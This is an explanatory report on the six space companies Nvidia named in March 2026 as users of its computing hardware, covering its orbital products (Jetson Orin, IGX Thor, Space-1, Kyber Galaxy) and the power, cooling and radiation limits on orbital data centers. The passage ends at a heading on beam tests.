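# The Six Space Companies Nvidia Named as Users of Its Computing Hardware in March 2026

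## What Nvidia announced and whom it named

On 16 March 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips train and run much of the world's artificial intelligence, announced a line of computing hardware for use in space. It made the announcement at GTC, its developer conference in San Jose, California. The line ranged from Jetson Orin, a palm-sized computer already on sale for robots and drones, to the Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, a future product for running large language models in orbit. According to NVIDIA's (2026) account of the keynote speech, the module shares its name with the company's newest chip architecture, which is named after Vera Rubin, the astronomer whose work revealed dark matter.

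Nvidia also named six companies that use its computing platforms: Aetherflux, Axiom Space, Kepler Communications, Planet Labs, Sophia Space and Starcloud. Their businesses vary. Planet sells satellite images of the Earth, Kepler relays data for other satellites, Axiom is building a space station, and Starcloud wants to put data centers in space.

People in the technology business often use the term "launch partners" for companies that a manufacturer names when it releases a product, as evidence of demand. NVIDIA (2026) did not use the term in its press release, which introduced the six as "industry leaders." Payload's *Nvidia Unveils New Hardware to Unlock Orbital Data Centers* called them customers, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin Space Module* called them partners. Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026) used the most cautious wording, describing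 them as companies "working with Nvidia." Nvidia published no orders or prices that would show whether the six were paying customers.

### Edge computing and orbital data centers

Many satellites collect more data than they can send to the ground. The downlink, the radio or laser connection that carries this data, works only while a ground station is in view. A satellite in low Earth orbit (up to about 2,000 km above the ground) is in view of a given station for only minutes per pass. The rest of the time, its pictures and radar readings stay in memory unless it can send them to another satellite over an optical link, a laser connection between two satellites or between a satellite and the ground.

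Edge computing is one way around the problem. It means processing data where it is collected, in this case on the satellite, with small low-power processors. For example, an imaging satellite passing over a forest can run a trained AI model on each picture, discard the cloudy ones, spot smoke in another and send down a short alert with the coordinates. It can send the full image later or not at all. Running a trained model is called inference, and it takes far less computing than training the model. NVIDIA's web page *Space Computing*, in the version online in early November 2026, put the gain at "hours to minutes." That is the vendor's figure and isn't tied to a particular mission, but a short message does need much less of the downlink than a stack of raw images.

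Size, weight and power, which engineers abbreviate as SWaP, limit edge computing on satellites. A Jetson Orin module draws at most some tens of watts. GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel, are the standard chips for training and running AI models. A data-center GPU can draw several hundred watts, which may be more than a small satellite has for everything on board.

An orbital data center consists of one or more satellites whose main job is to run computing work for customers, using processors of the class found in data centers on Earth. An edge processor, by contrast, is carried on a satellite that has another main purpose. In an orbital data center, most of the spacecraft around the computer exists to supply power and get rid of heat. The power comes from solar panels, so designers favor the dawn–dusk orbit, a near-polar orbit along the line between day and night, where a satellite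 is in sunlight almost all the time. Because there is no air to carry heat away, it has to leave through a radiator, a surface that sheds it as infrared radiation. The chips must also tolerate single-event upsets, which are errors that a single energetic particle can cause as it passes through.

Size also affects how the hardware gets to orbit. A small satellite with an edge processor can go up on a rideshare, a rocket flight carrying many small satellites from different owners, who share the cost. A large orbital data center would need much more of a rocket's capacity, or many rockets.

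The two ideas also have different competitors. An edge processor competes with the downlink, which is slow and expensive. An orbital data center that takes in work from Earth faces much harder competition from data centers on the ground, which have a grid connection and technicians who can replace a dead board in an afternoon. Ian Buck, Nvidia's vice president of hyperscale and high-performance computing, made both kinds of argument for the company's newest orbital hardware in December 2026, saying that it would add inference capacity for users on the ground and that it would sit close to the satellites that gather data. Skye Jacobs, who reported on the briefing in TechSpot's *Nvidia's Kyber Galaxy is a space-ready Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), judged the second argument more concrete. The categories also overlap there, since an orbital data center could receive images from a neighboring satellite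 over an optical link and process them in place of an edge processor.

Nvidia draws the line between orbital data centers and other satellites less sharply. *Space Computing* defines orbital data centers as satellites with "GPU-class hardware" that process AI work in space instead of sending raw data to Earth. Jetson Orin contains a small GPU, so an ordinary imaging satellite carrying one might qualify, which would raise the number of companies building orbital data centers. Classifying satellites by their main purpose avoids this problem. Planet's satellites are mainly for taking images, so they would not count as data centers however good their onboard computers become.

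### The wording of the press release

Nvidia made its central claim about the six companies in one sentence, writing that they "are using" its accelerated computing platforms to power their next missions "across orbital and ground environments." Both parts of the claim are broad. In the release, Nvidia used "platforms" for both satellite hardware and data center products, including the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, a GPU for processing satellite images on Earth. A company that processes its image archive on Nvidia chips in an ordinary data center would fit the description even if it had never sent Nvidia hardware into space.

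The sentence also could not mean that the six were flying Space-1, which NVIDIA said would be available "at a later date." Jetson Orin and the GPU for ground processing were available on the day of the announcement, as was IGX Thor, a more powerful computer for industrial and other demanding uses. Payload wrote the next day that customers weren't waiting for the new module.

Some coverage confused Nvidia's space products and who uses them. ForkLog's *Nvidia plans an orbital data‑centre platform* (2026) reported that several companies will use the Space-1 module in their missions, and it described IGX Thor and Jetson Orin, which are separate products, as parts of that module. Nvidia opened its release with two bullet points, one listing the space hardware, with Space-1 first, and the next listing the six users, so a quick reader could easily mistake the second for a list of Space-1 buyers.

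Nvidia printed one statement each from the chief executives of five of the six companies. These are more informative, and the products they mention vary a good deal.

| Company | Business | Chief executive quoted | Nvidia product in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetherflux | Satellites for solar power and computing | Baiju Bhatt | Space-1 Vera Rubin Module |
| Axiom Space | Private astronaut flights; a commercial space station | None | None |
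| Kepler Communications | A network that relays data between satellites and the ground | Mina Mitry | Jetson Orin |
| Planet Labs | Daily images of the Earth | Will Marshall | CorrDiff AI models |
| Sophia Space | Passively cooled computers in orbit that run customers' software | Rob DeMillo | Jetson Orin |
| Starcloud | Orbital data centers | Philip Johnston | None |

Only Bhatt mentioned Space-1, describing it in the present tense as something that "delivers" AI computing in orbit on solar power, although it was the one product in the announcement that nobody could buy in March 2026. Aetherflux may have been designing around it or using other Nvidia hardware in the meantime. Bhatt's statement doesn't show which, and is better evidence of what the company planned to fly than of what it already had.

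Mitry of Kepler and DeMillo of Sophia Space both chose the small computer, Jetson Orin. Kepler uses it to manage and route data across its satellites. Mitry spoke of it as working equipment, and Tom's Hardware accordingly described Kepler as deploying the chip across its constellation. Sophia Space sells computing in orbit as a service, which is closer to the orbital data center idea than to edge computing. DeMillo nevertheless named an edge processor, and the stated reason was strict limits on size, weight and power.

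Marshall said that Planet was using CorrDiff, Nvidia software best known for turning coarse weather data into finer detail, to turn raw pixels into usable findings in near real time. Marshall also spoke of building Nvidia's platform into Planet's work "from space to ground," but did not say which chip goes where. CorrDiff's AI models could run on the satellites or on the ground. The ground matters to Planet at least as much as the satellites do, because its archive of past images is there.

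Johnston named no product, which is odd for the company with the most ambitious plans of the six. Starcloud already had an Nvidia H100, a standard data center GPU, in orbit on its first satellite, so the words "are using" were literally true of it. But the H100 was not among the products Nvidia presented for space that day, and the release mentioned it only as a comparison for Space-1. Johnston spoke instead of bringing "true hyperscale-class AI computing to orbit." "Hyperscale" is the industry's word for the giant data centers that cloud companies run, which are vastly larger than one satellite with an H100.

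Starcloud already had closer ties to Nvidia than an ordinary customer would. Nvidia has invested in the company, which belongs to Inception, Nvidia's program for startups. Before Starcloud's first satellite flew, Nvidia's *How Starcloud Is Bringing Data Centers to Outer Space* publicized the startup's plan for a 5-gigawatt orbital data center, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors.

The release mentions the remaining company, Axiom, only by name. It quotes nobody from Axiom and links no product to the company, so details of how Axiom uses Nvidia's hardware have to come from Axiom itself.

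Nvidia gave no launch dates, satellite numbers or chip quantities for any of the six companies. In the release's legal text, it warns that many of the products and features are offered only "on a when-and-if-available basis," and it lists its expectations about its partners among the statements that may prove wrong. Such language is routine for a listed company, but it is a fair guide to how far readers can rely on the announcement. The release is good evidence that the six had some working relationship with Nvidia in March 2026, but weak evidence of what any of them would put in orbit, or when.

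### How the list changed

By early November 2026, Nvidia's website listed eight partners in orbital data centers. Axiom, Kepler, Sophia Space and Starcloud were still among them, along with four companies that the March release had not named: Vast, Muon Space, Firefly Aerospace and Cowboy Space Corporation. Aetherflux and Planet no longer seemed to be listed.

All six companies were still on the page, so the change was smaller than it appeared. Cowboy Space Corporation is Aetherflux under a new name. Planet was no longer listed as an orbital data center partner, but it still appeared in a separate answer about AI on board satellites, as an example of a company that turns imagery into intelligence in orbit with Nvidia's help. That placement suits Planet better because its main business is imaging. The only new companies were Firefly, which builds rockets and lunar landers; Muon, which builds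 satellites; and Vast, which is developing space stations.

The page repeated one source of confusion. NVIDIA wrote that it makes orbital data centers possible "through the Space-1 Vera Rubin module" and then listed the eight partners, as if they had Space-1 in common. But two of them, Kepler and Sophia Space, had mentioned Jetson Orin in March. The next answer on the page described Jetson Orin and IGX Thor as the leading hardware for computing in orbit today.

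On 1 December, Nvidia made a second and bigger announcement at a GTC conference in Washington. In that day's press release, NVIDIA (2026) presented Kyber Galaxy, a version of its Vera Rubin data center rack redesigned for orbit. Nvidia is developing it jointly with SpaceX, which was not one of the six companies. Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, supplied a statement about flying such computers on the company's planned Starmind satellites. According to TechSpot, Nvidia had named no other customer for the system, which it plans to launch in 2027.

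Nvidia's work with SpaceX could both hurt and help a company such as Starcloud. SpaceX would be a rival in orbital computing with its own rockets and an early claim on Nvidia's most powerful space hardware. But Nvidia promised that the joint work would produce a reference architecture, a standard design that other space companies could use to build their own systems. None of the six has a published order for such a system.

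Planet featured most prominently in the December material. In a technical blog post published the same day, NVIDIA (2026) presented it as an early adopter of GeoNeMo, a free software toolkit that helps AI agents work with maps, satellite images and radar data. Planet is using the toolkit to prepare images and make them easier to search. According to an AI-generated summary at the top of the post, Planet's Pelican satellites carry Jetson Orin, and its next generation, Owl, is due to carry the newer Jetson Thor. Marshall named no chip in the March statement.

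Nvidia also rewrote its space computing page. An answer about Kyber Galaxy replaced the one that had listed the eight orbital data center partners. The companies now mentioned in the questions and answers are Aethero, Aitech, EDGX, EIZO and WOLF, which all make rugged computers with Nvidia chips. According to the new text, Nvidia provides the computing systems for an orbital data center, and its partners have to find the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch. The page's description of the hardware no longer includes Space-1, the module that Bhatt had praised in March.

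## The Nvidia hardware: Jetson Orin, IGX Thor, Space-1 and Kyber Galaxy

Nvidia has presented four computers for use in orbit. Jetson Orin and IGX Thor are already sold for robots and industrial machines, and they also suit satellites. Space-1 and Kyber Galaxy, neither of which has flown, are meant to bring Nvidia's newest data center chips to orbit. The fastest is, on paper, about 13,000 times as fast as the slowest, so it matters which one a company means when it says it uses Nvidia hardware in space.

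Nvidia's speed ratings depend on the length of the numbers used in the calculations. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed but reduces precision. Trained AI models often still work well at lower precision, so Nvidia rates its newest chips with 4-bit numbers and its older ones with 8-bit numbers. The ratings for Orin and Thor also assume sparsity, which doubles the speed again by letting the chip skip zeros in a model that engineers have prepared for it. All the ratings are peak speeds, which chips seldom reach in real work.

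| Product | Peak rate, in quadrillions of operations per second | Memory | Power draw | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin (largest module) | 0.275 (8-bit, with sparsity) | 64 GB | 15–60 W | On sale |
| IGX Thor (T5000 module) | 2.07 (4-bit, with sparsity) | 128 GB | 40–130 W | On sale |
| Space-1 Vera Rubin Module | Not published | Not published | Not published | No release date; gone from Nvidia's product page |
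| Kyber Galaxy | 3,600 (4-bit) | Not published; 20.7 TB in the ground version | Not published; 156–227 kW in the ground version | First launch planned for 2027 |

### Jetson Orin

Jetson Orin is a family of modules, small circuit boards that each combine a general-purpose processor, a GPU and memory. The table shows the largest, the AGX Orin 64GB. Engineers can cap its power to suit the satellite, but doing so slows the module down. The smaller Orin NX has up to 16 GB of memory and typically runs on 10 to 25 watts.

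Memory limits the size of the AI models a computer can run. A model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) takes up 8 GB if each parameter occupies one byte. An AGX Orin has ample room for software that recognizes clouds or ships, and enough for a medium-sized language model, but the largest language models need many times more memory.

In March, NVIDIA proposed that Orin handle camera images, navigation and sensor data aboard satellites and servicing vehicles. Servicing vehicles are spacecraft that inspect, refuel or repair other spacecraft.

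NVIDIA called Orin a "spacecraft-ready module" on its website in early November, but several specialist firms sell tougher computers built around it. NVIDIA lists some of these firms on its current product page. EDGX's Sterna computer, which has already flown, contains an Orin NX and is for small satellites, including ones on five-year missions. Aitech sells an Orin computer for low Earth orbit, and WOLF makes a board that combines an AGX Orin with a networking chip that moves up to 100 gigabits per second. A satellite company can buy one of these products instead of working out its own way to protect a commercial module.

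### IGX Thor

Thor is a newer chip than Orin, and its rating is seven and a half times as high, but Thor's rating is for 4-bit numbers and Orin's is for 8-bit numbers. When both use 8-bit numbers, Thor is a little under four times as fast. Adding a separate graphics card to IGX Thor raises the combined rating to about 5.6 quadrillion operations per second, but the card alone can draw 300 watts, which is too much for many small satellites.

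The same chip is available as Jetson Thor, which Planet intends to fly on its Owl satellites. The IGX version adds features for industrial and medical machines. These include functional safety, which lets the computer detect its own faults and respond predictably, and secure boot, which prevents it from starting software that lacks a valid digital signature. Both are useful on a satellite that no technician can visit. NVIDIA also offers long-term software support, and says IGX Thor is meant to process sensor data on board and let spacecraft operate on their own.

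It is hard to tell how much Thor has flown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in the March keynote that "Thor is radiation approved, and we're in satellites," according to Mobility Engineering's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit*. "Radiation approved" is not a standard engineering term. A useful statement would give the radiation dose the chip survived and how often particles caused errors. It is also unclear whether Huang meant IGX Thor, Jetson Thor or the chip in general. None of the five chief executives quoted in the March release mentioned IGX Thor, and the five rugged computers on Nvidia's product page all use Jetson modules.

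### Space-1

Space-1 was the main new product in March, but Nvidia published little about it and did not give its power draw, total computing rate or memory size. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia previews Vera Rubin Space-1 Module for orbital data centers* (2026) noted the shortage of information and added only that the module builds on Vera Rubin, which combines two Rubin GPUs with one Vera CPU (a general-purpose processor). According to StorageReview's *SpaceXAI Adopts NVIDIA Vera CPUs for Grok*, Nvidia's conference slide showed a module with four GPUs, which would be two such combinations.

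Mobility Engineering also listed a ConnectX-9 networking chip and a Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch among the parts. Both are on NVIDIA's list of six chips for the whole Rubin platform, so the article may describe the ground hardware more than the module.

The ground version of the Vera Rubin rack has 72 GPUs, so a rough estimate for four GPUs is one eighteenth of the rack's totals: about 1.15 TB of memory, 200 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and 9 to 13 kilowatts. A satellite would need far more power for this than for a Jetson Orin. In return, it could run large language models. NVIDIA intends the module for that and for analyzing heavy streams of data from instruments in space.

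Space-1, IGX Thor and Jetson Orin are separate products. Nvidia described each in its own paragraph of the release and gave Thor and Orin a different availability date from Space-1. Via Satellite introduced the two smaller platforms with the word "separately." Several other outlets reported that Space-1 contains them. Shein (2026), in *Nvidia Launches Space-Ready AI Platforms for Orbital Data Centers*, wrote that the module "includes the IGX Thor and Jetson Orin platforms." CNBC made the same mistake in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Announces Vera Rubin Space-1 Chip System For Orbital AI Data Centers* (2026), as did ForkLog. The likely cause is the summary at the top of the release, where Nvidia listed "Space-1 Vera Rubin Module, IGX Thor and Jetson Orin platforms" in a row, so that a reader can take the second and third names for parts of the first.

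The mistake makes any company with a Jetson Orin in orbit look like a Space-1 user. Tom's Hardware went further and wrote that six space companies were "understood to have already deployed the platform." Space-1 was not yet on sale, so they can't have deployed it.

Nvidia was still developing the module at that point. Huang told the audience that "we're working with our partners" on it and that engineers still had to figure out how to cool such systems in space, according to Newsquawk's *Nvidia (NVDA) launches Space Computing*. The company had given no date by early November, and by December it had removed the module from its product page. Nvidia doesn't appear to have announced a finished Space-1, a test of one or a delivery to any customer.

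### The claim of 25 times the H100

Nvidia published only one performance figure for Space-1. It said the GPU offers a gain in computing power of "up to 25x" for "space-based inferencing" over the H100, the 2022 model that Starcloud has in orbit.

This compares one GPU with one GPU. Payload applied the figure to the whole module, which would understate the module's compute if it has four GPUs, because at 25 times each they would total up to 100 times one H100. On the November version of its product page, NVIDIA promised "up to 25x more AI compute per GPU" but no longer mentioned the H100 or said what the comparison was with.

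Nvidia did not say which number format, power level or AI model it used to measure the gain, but the figure matches a simple calculation from its specifications. Nvidia rates Kyber Galaxy at 3.6 exaflops, or 3,600 petaflops, in its 4-bit format, which is 50 petaflops for each of the 72 GPUs. (A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations per second.) It rates the H100 at about 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers and no sparsity, so the ratio is about 25.

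If that is where the figure comes from, it compares 4-bit arithmetic on the new chip with 8-bit arithmetic on the old one. This can be justified, because the H100 has no hardware for 4-bit calculations and a customer whose model works well with 4-bit numbers would benefit from using them on the newer chip. But some models lose accuracy with 4-bit numbers. Nvidia rates Rubin at about 17.5 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, roughly nine times the H100's rate.

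Memory speed may narrow the gap further. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and for each piece the GPU has to read much of the model from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast the model answers. Rubin's memory moves about 22 terabytes per second, roughly six and a half times the H100's rate of about 3.35.

On a satellite, the gain per watt matters more than the gain per chip. Nvidia's standard H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts for eight GPUs, or about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the other parts. The ground version of the Vera Rubin rack draws up to 227 kilowatts, or about 3.2 kilowatts per GPU. If both machines reach their peak rates at full power, the 25-fold gain per GPU becomes about tenfold per watt, or less than fourfold when both use 8-bit numbers.

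The claim is good evidence that a Rubin GPU can do much more than an H100. But a satellite would need more than twice the power and cooling to replace an H100 with a Rubin GPU, so the claim doesn't mean that the swap would let it do 25 times the work. Despite the words "space-based," the calculation would give the same result for computers on the ground.

### Kyber Galaxy

Kyber Galaxy is a much larger machine than Space-1. Its origins were public by August, when NVIDIA (2026) announced that SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX, would base its first Starmind satellite on a modified version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, the ground rack with 72 GPUs. StorageReview called the plan for orbit the "more speculative half" of an announcement that otherwise concerned computers on Earth. The product received its name on 1 December.

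Like the ground rack, the machine has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, which work together as one computer. CNBC reported 32 CPUs, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) notes the discrepancy. Nvidia's own figure of 36 is surely right, because it divides evenly among the 18 compute blades (removable trays of processors), each with two CPUs and four GPUs. Nine more blades contain the switches that connect the GPUs.

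Nvidia made the rack smaller by replacing the spine of cables at the back of the ground version with a midplane. The compute blades plug into this rigid circuit board, which sits between them and the switches, as GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) explains. Nvidia also chose materials that give off little gas in a vacuum, because the gas can settle on lenses and other sensitive surfaces, and designed the electronics to recover from single-event upsets.

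Nvidia wrote in its technical blog post that the design "targets" one-third of the mass and volume of the ground version, but Ian Buck, the Nvidia vice president who briefed reporters, said engineers had already achieved the reduction and put the weight at about half a metric ton. TechSpot could not tell whether that weight included the radiators, solar arrays and the rest of the satellite. GeekRadar took the one-third targets to cover only the computing package, which seems more likely because the ground rack used for comparison has no solar arrays or radiators either.

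The name also causes some confusion because Nvidia uses Kyber for a different rack on the ground, which has 144 GPUs of a later type called Rubin Ultra. Kyber Galaxy has half as many GPUs and uses the earlier chip. Both designs use a midplane. *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) cites the analyst firm SemiAnalysis, which blamed midplane problems for the ground rack's reported delay. The orbital midplane connects fewer GPUs and may be easier to make, but it is a new part in a machine that nobody can repair after launch.

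Power is the most important missing figure. Nvidia's October data sheet for the ground rack lists three settings: 156, 187 and 227 kilowatts, according to Voltgrid News. Even the lowest exceeds the 84 to 120 kilowatts that NASA gives for the International Space Station's original solar arrays. Nvidia could run the chips more slowly in orbit to save power, but then the satellite would fall short of 3.6 exaflops. A satellite with enough electricity might still have to slow its chips because its radiators can't shed heat fast enough, as GeekRadar points out. Nvidia has not published a figure for the computing rate the system could sustain over a whole orbit.

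The launch planned for 2027 may come late in the year. In an August post on X, included in Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* (2026), Elon Musk gave the last quarter of 2027 for the launch and 2028 for "significant scale." The December press release gives no launch date, according to Voltgrid News, and Nvidia has not announced a price.

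### The NVL4-class version

Nvidia says on its current product page that Kyber Galaxy will bring both "NVL72- and Vera Rubin NVL4-class performance" to orbit. The number in each name is the number of GPUs, so the smaller NVL4 has four. On Earth, the NVL4 is a building block for scientific computing, and Nvidia expected manufacturers to have systems with it in the last quarter of 2026.

The Space-1 slide also shows four GPUs, and the NVL4-class version appeared on the product page when Space-1 disappeared. Nvidia hasn't said whether one has replaced the other or whether they are the same module under two names. It also hasn't given a weight, power draw or launch date for the NVL4-class version, so the two can't be compared beyond their GPU count.

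Most of the six companies named in March would probably find the smaller version easier to use, because a full Kyber Galaxy needs a spacecraft designed around it. The smaller version's share of the ground rack's power would be 9 to 13 kilowatts, the same as estimated above for a four-GPU Space-1 and within the range of large communications satellites.

### What the buyer has to add

With either version, NVIDIA supplies only the computer, and the customer has to arrange the rest of the satellite and a launch. SpaceX can provide these itself for the first Kyber Galaxy, but a startup would have to build or buy them.

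Nvidia has not made clear exactly which parts of the cooling it is responsible for. The design it presented with SpaceX includes radiators that unfold in orbit and liquid loops that carry heat away from the chips, yet the product page assigns cooling to the partners. Perhaps Nvidia will supply the plumbing inside the computer and expect the spacecraft builder to connect it to the radiators. Nvidia and SpaceX have promised other companies a shared design that could settle the question, but they have not published it.

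All of these machines run programs written for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs, so a company can develop and test an application on an ordinary computer and then send it to a satellite. The company may still have to shrink its AI model, because software that fills a rack on the ground won't fit in the 64 GB of memory on a Jetson Orin.

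## Power, heat and radiation in orbit

The amount of supporting equipment a computer needs in orbit depends mainly on how much power it draws. Eight kilowatts would run a handful of data center GPUs, and 200 kilowatts would run something like Kyber Galaxy. Comparing these two loads shows how quickly the equipment grows.

### Solar power

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to every square meter that faces the Sun. Ordinary silicon cells turn about a fifth of it into electricity. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a study for Google's plan to put AI chips in orbit, assumes 22% efficiency and cells covering 90% of the panel, which gives about 270 watts per square meter. Real panels also lose power in wiring and conversion, and as they warm up. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in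 Space?* (2026), a feasibility study by the research organization Forethought, estimates that SpaceX's Starlink V3 panels produce about 196 watts per square meter. At these rates, 8 kilowatts requires 30 to 41 square meters of panel, and 200 kilowatts requires 740 to 1,020, up to about four tennis courts.

Radiation wears out solar cells too. Forethought assumes that cheap silicon cells lose 8% of their output a year, leaving 66% after five years, so the array has to be about one and a half times as large at launch to make up for the loss. Cells made for spacecraft last far longer but cost roughly a hundred times as much per watt.

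A satellite 550 km up circles the Earth in about 95 minutes and, in an unfavorable orbit, spends about 35 of them in the Earth's shadow, running on batteries. In *Orbital Data Centers* (2026), Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives formulas for sizing those batteries. With mid-range values for battery capacity and wear, the formulas give about 60 kg of batteries for the 8-kilowatt satellite and 1.5 metric tons for the 200-kilowatt one. The solar panels also have to be about two-thirds larger, because they recharge the batteries while powering the computer.

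A dawn–dusk orbit avoids most eclipses. The length of an eclipse depends on the angle between the Sun's direction and the orbital plane. At 550 km, a satellite has no eclipses when that angle exceeds 67 degrees, as it does for roughly nine months of the year in a dawn–dusk orbit. The Earth's equatorial bulge keeps the orbit aligned with the Sun by slowly turning the orbital plane once a year. In the other three months, the tilt of the Earth's axis causes eclipses of up to about 20 minutes. An operator can pause the computing during these eclipses, so the satellite needs only a small battery to keep its essential systems running.

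A solar panel in a dawn–dusk orbit has almost no nights and no clouds, and Forethought estimates that it yields three to five times as much energy over a year as the same panel at a good site on the ground. taranis.ie's *Datacenters in space are a terrible, horrible, no good idea*, an essay by a former NASA engineer with a doctorate in space electronics, objects that a solar panel in space works little better than one on a roof, since the atmosphere absorbs only a modest share of the light. That is fair at noon on a clear day, but not for the energy produced over a whole year.

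The essay's point about size is harder to answer. The International Space Station's solar array covers about 2,500 square meters and took several Space Shuttle flights to install. Its output peaks at a little over 200 kilowatts, enough for about three racks of GPUs. Newer panels would need perhaps half that area, but that would still be an enormous array to unfold from one rocket.

### Getting rid of the heat

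Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat. *Data centers in space make no sense to me* (2026), a post on the physics blog nanoscale views, points out that a vacuum is an excellent insulator. A vacuum flask keeps coffee hot for the same reason. The coldness of space doesn't help much because there is no cold material touching the hardware to absorb its heat.

The infrared radiation that a surface gives off follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

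power = emissivity × 5.67×10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

Power is in watts, area in square meters and temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates, on a scale from 0 to 1; good radiator paint reaches about 0.9. At 300 K, or 27 °C, each face of a panel with that paint emits 413 watts per square meter, so a panel radiating from both faces emits 827. Radiating 8,000 watts therefore takes just under 10 square meters of panel, and 200,000 watts takes about 240.

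The panel also absorbs direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from the Earth and infrared radiation from the Earth. Forethought calculates that a panel with one face pointed directly at the Sun, and white paint that absorbs only 9% of sunlight, absorbs 137 watts of heat per square meter. This is somewhat too low because Forethought also applies the 9% to the Earth's infrared. A surface that emits infrared well also absorbs it well, so Turyshev uses the emissivity for that term. This correction raises the absorbed heat to about 185 watts per square meter.

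| Waste heat | Radiator temperature | Panel area, emission only | Panel area with absorbed heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kW | 300 K (27 °C) | 9.7 m² | 12 m² |
| 8 kW | 330 K (57 °C) | 6.6 m² | 7.8 m² |
| 200 kW | 300 K (27 °C) | 242 m² | 311 m² |
| 200 kW | 330 K (57 °C) | 165 m² | 195 m² |

A radiator that stays edge-on to the Sun, which is easy in a dawn–dusk orbit, comes much closer to the figures in the emission-only column. Turyshev's estimate is larger, at 2,500 square meters for a megawatt of computing or 500 square meters for 200 kilowatts. It counts only one radiating face and allows for other parts of the spacecraft blocking the radiator's view of space.

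A radiator's heat output rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so warming it from 300 to 330 K reduces the area needed by about a third. The chips limit how warm it can be. Heat flows only from hotter to cooler things, so the radiator has to be cooler than the chip, and the temperature drops at each step through the chip's casing, the metal plate on top of it, the coolant and the panel. According to Forethought, today's GPUs slow down at about 83 to 85 °C and the coolant runs 15 to 25 degrees below the chip, so coolant above 40 to 60 °C is hardly practical. A radiator at 330 K (57 °C) is already near that limit, and one at 350 K (77 °C) leaves almost no margin. Pumping the coolant faster narrows the temperature gap between chip and radiator, but the pumps draw power, which also becomes heat.

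*The hype is real for space-based data centres. So are the challenges* (Pan, 2026) argues that cooling may be the industry's biggest obstacle. The taranis.ie essay scales up one of the space station's cooling systems to 200 kilowatts and gets a radiator of 531 square meters, which it mistakenly describes as 2.6 times the size of the solar array. The station's array is 2,500 square meters, so the radiator would be about a fifth of its size. In general, a radiator needs less than half the area of the array, because a square meter of solar panel supplies 200 to 270 watts while a square meter of radiator sheds more than 600. Anyone who can build the array can therefore build the radiator. *Cooling in space* (Longest Path Search, 2026), which works through the physics from the beginning, also concludes that cooling in orbit is feasible.

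Weight is the stronger objection. Forethought estimates that the space station's radiators shed about 13 watts per kilogram, so at that rate, shedding 200 kilowatts would take 15 metric tons of radiators. It expects thin carbon-fiber panels to shed about 175 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to a little over a ton, but nobody has flown such panels at this scale. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) assumes an even lighter design, with a 2-by-3-meter radiator that weighs about 5 kg and sheds 2 kilowatts. That is under 1 kg per square meter, compared with Turyshev's range of 2 to 10, which includes supports and protection against punctures.

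A small meteoroid or fleck of debris can puncture a coolant loop and drain it, and the chance of a hit grows with the area exposed. Turyshev proposes dividing the radiator into sections with valves between them, so that one hole disables only part of it. Forethought replies that Starlink has had no confirmed failure from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years. However, Starlink satellites don't carry hundreds of square meters of coolant pipes.

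Some designers want to avoid most of the plumbing used for cooling. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes panels of 1 to 4 square meters with solar cells on one side, a radiator on the other and chips in between. Each chip has its own patch of radiator, so heat travels only a short distance and needs no pumps. The proposed satellite would have thousands of these panels and run at 16 megawatts, far more than anything under construction. Sophia Space's passively cooled tiles follow a similar idea.

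Google's test satellite is due to carry four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, with 1,000 watts of solar power. *Google's orbital AI data center test packs four TPUs* (Haslam, 2026) reports these figures and says overheating will limit each run to 15 minutes. By the radiator law, shedding a kilowatt of heat at 300 K takes less than 2 square meters of radiator, so the limit probably comes from the satellite's small size.

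### What radiation does to chips

Radiation wears a chip out over years. Charge builds up in the insulating layers of its transistors, making the transistors switch more slowly and leak more current until the chip fails or draws more power than the satellite can supply. The damage depends on the total dose, which is the energy the chip has absorbed per kilogram since launch. The dose is measured in rads (one rad is 0.01 joules per kilogram) or krad (thousands of rads).

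A single particle can also disrupt or damage a chip at any moment. A single-event upset typically flips a bit in memory but leaves the chip unharmed. Sometimes the processor hangs until it restarts. Latch-up is more dangerous because the particle's trail of charge switches on an unwanted path across the chip's power supply. The path keeps conducting, and the current can burn out the chip unless a protective circuit cuts the power quickly.

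According to Forethought, the radiation dose behind 10 mm of aluminum is about 50 rad a year at 400 km, 150 at 550 km and 1,000 to 2,000 at 800 km, where the satellite is closer to the inner radiation belt. Five years at 550 km add up to about 750 rad, far less than chips designed for spacecraft can tolerate. Microchip rates its new spaceflight processor at 100 krad and has tested it to 200 krad, according to EconoTimes' *Microchip Reports 200-krad TID Result for Spaceflight Processor* (2026).

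Radiation-hardened chips are slower than ordinary ones. The taranis.ie essay rates typical space processors as roughly equal to a PowerPC chip from 2005, and calls GPUs the worst case for radiation because they combine tiny transistors with a very large area for particles to hit. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules out hardened chips for AI in orbit because they are slow and expensive. If so, AI in orbit depends on how well ordinary chips withstand radiation.

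### Beam tests of commercial hardware

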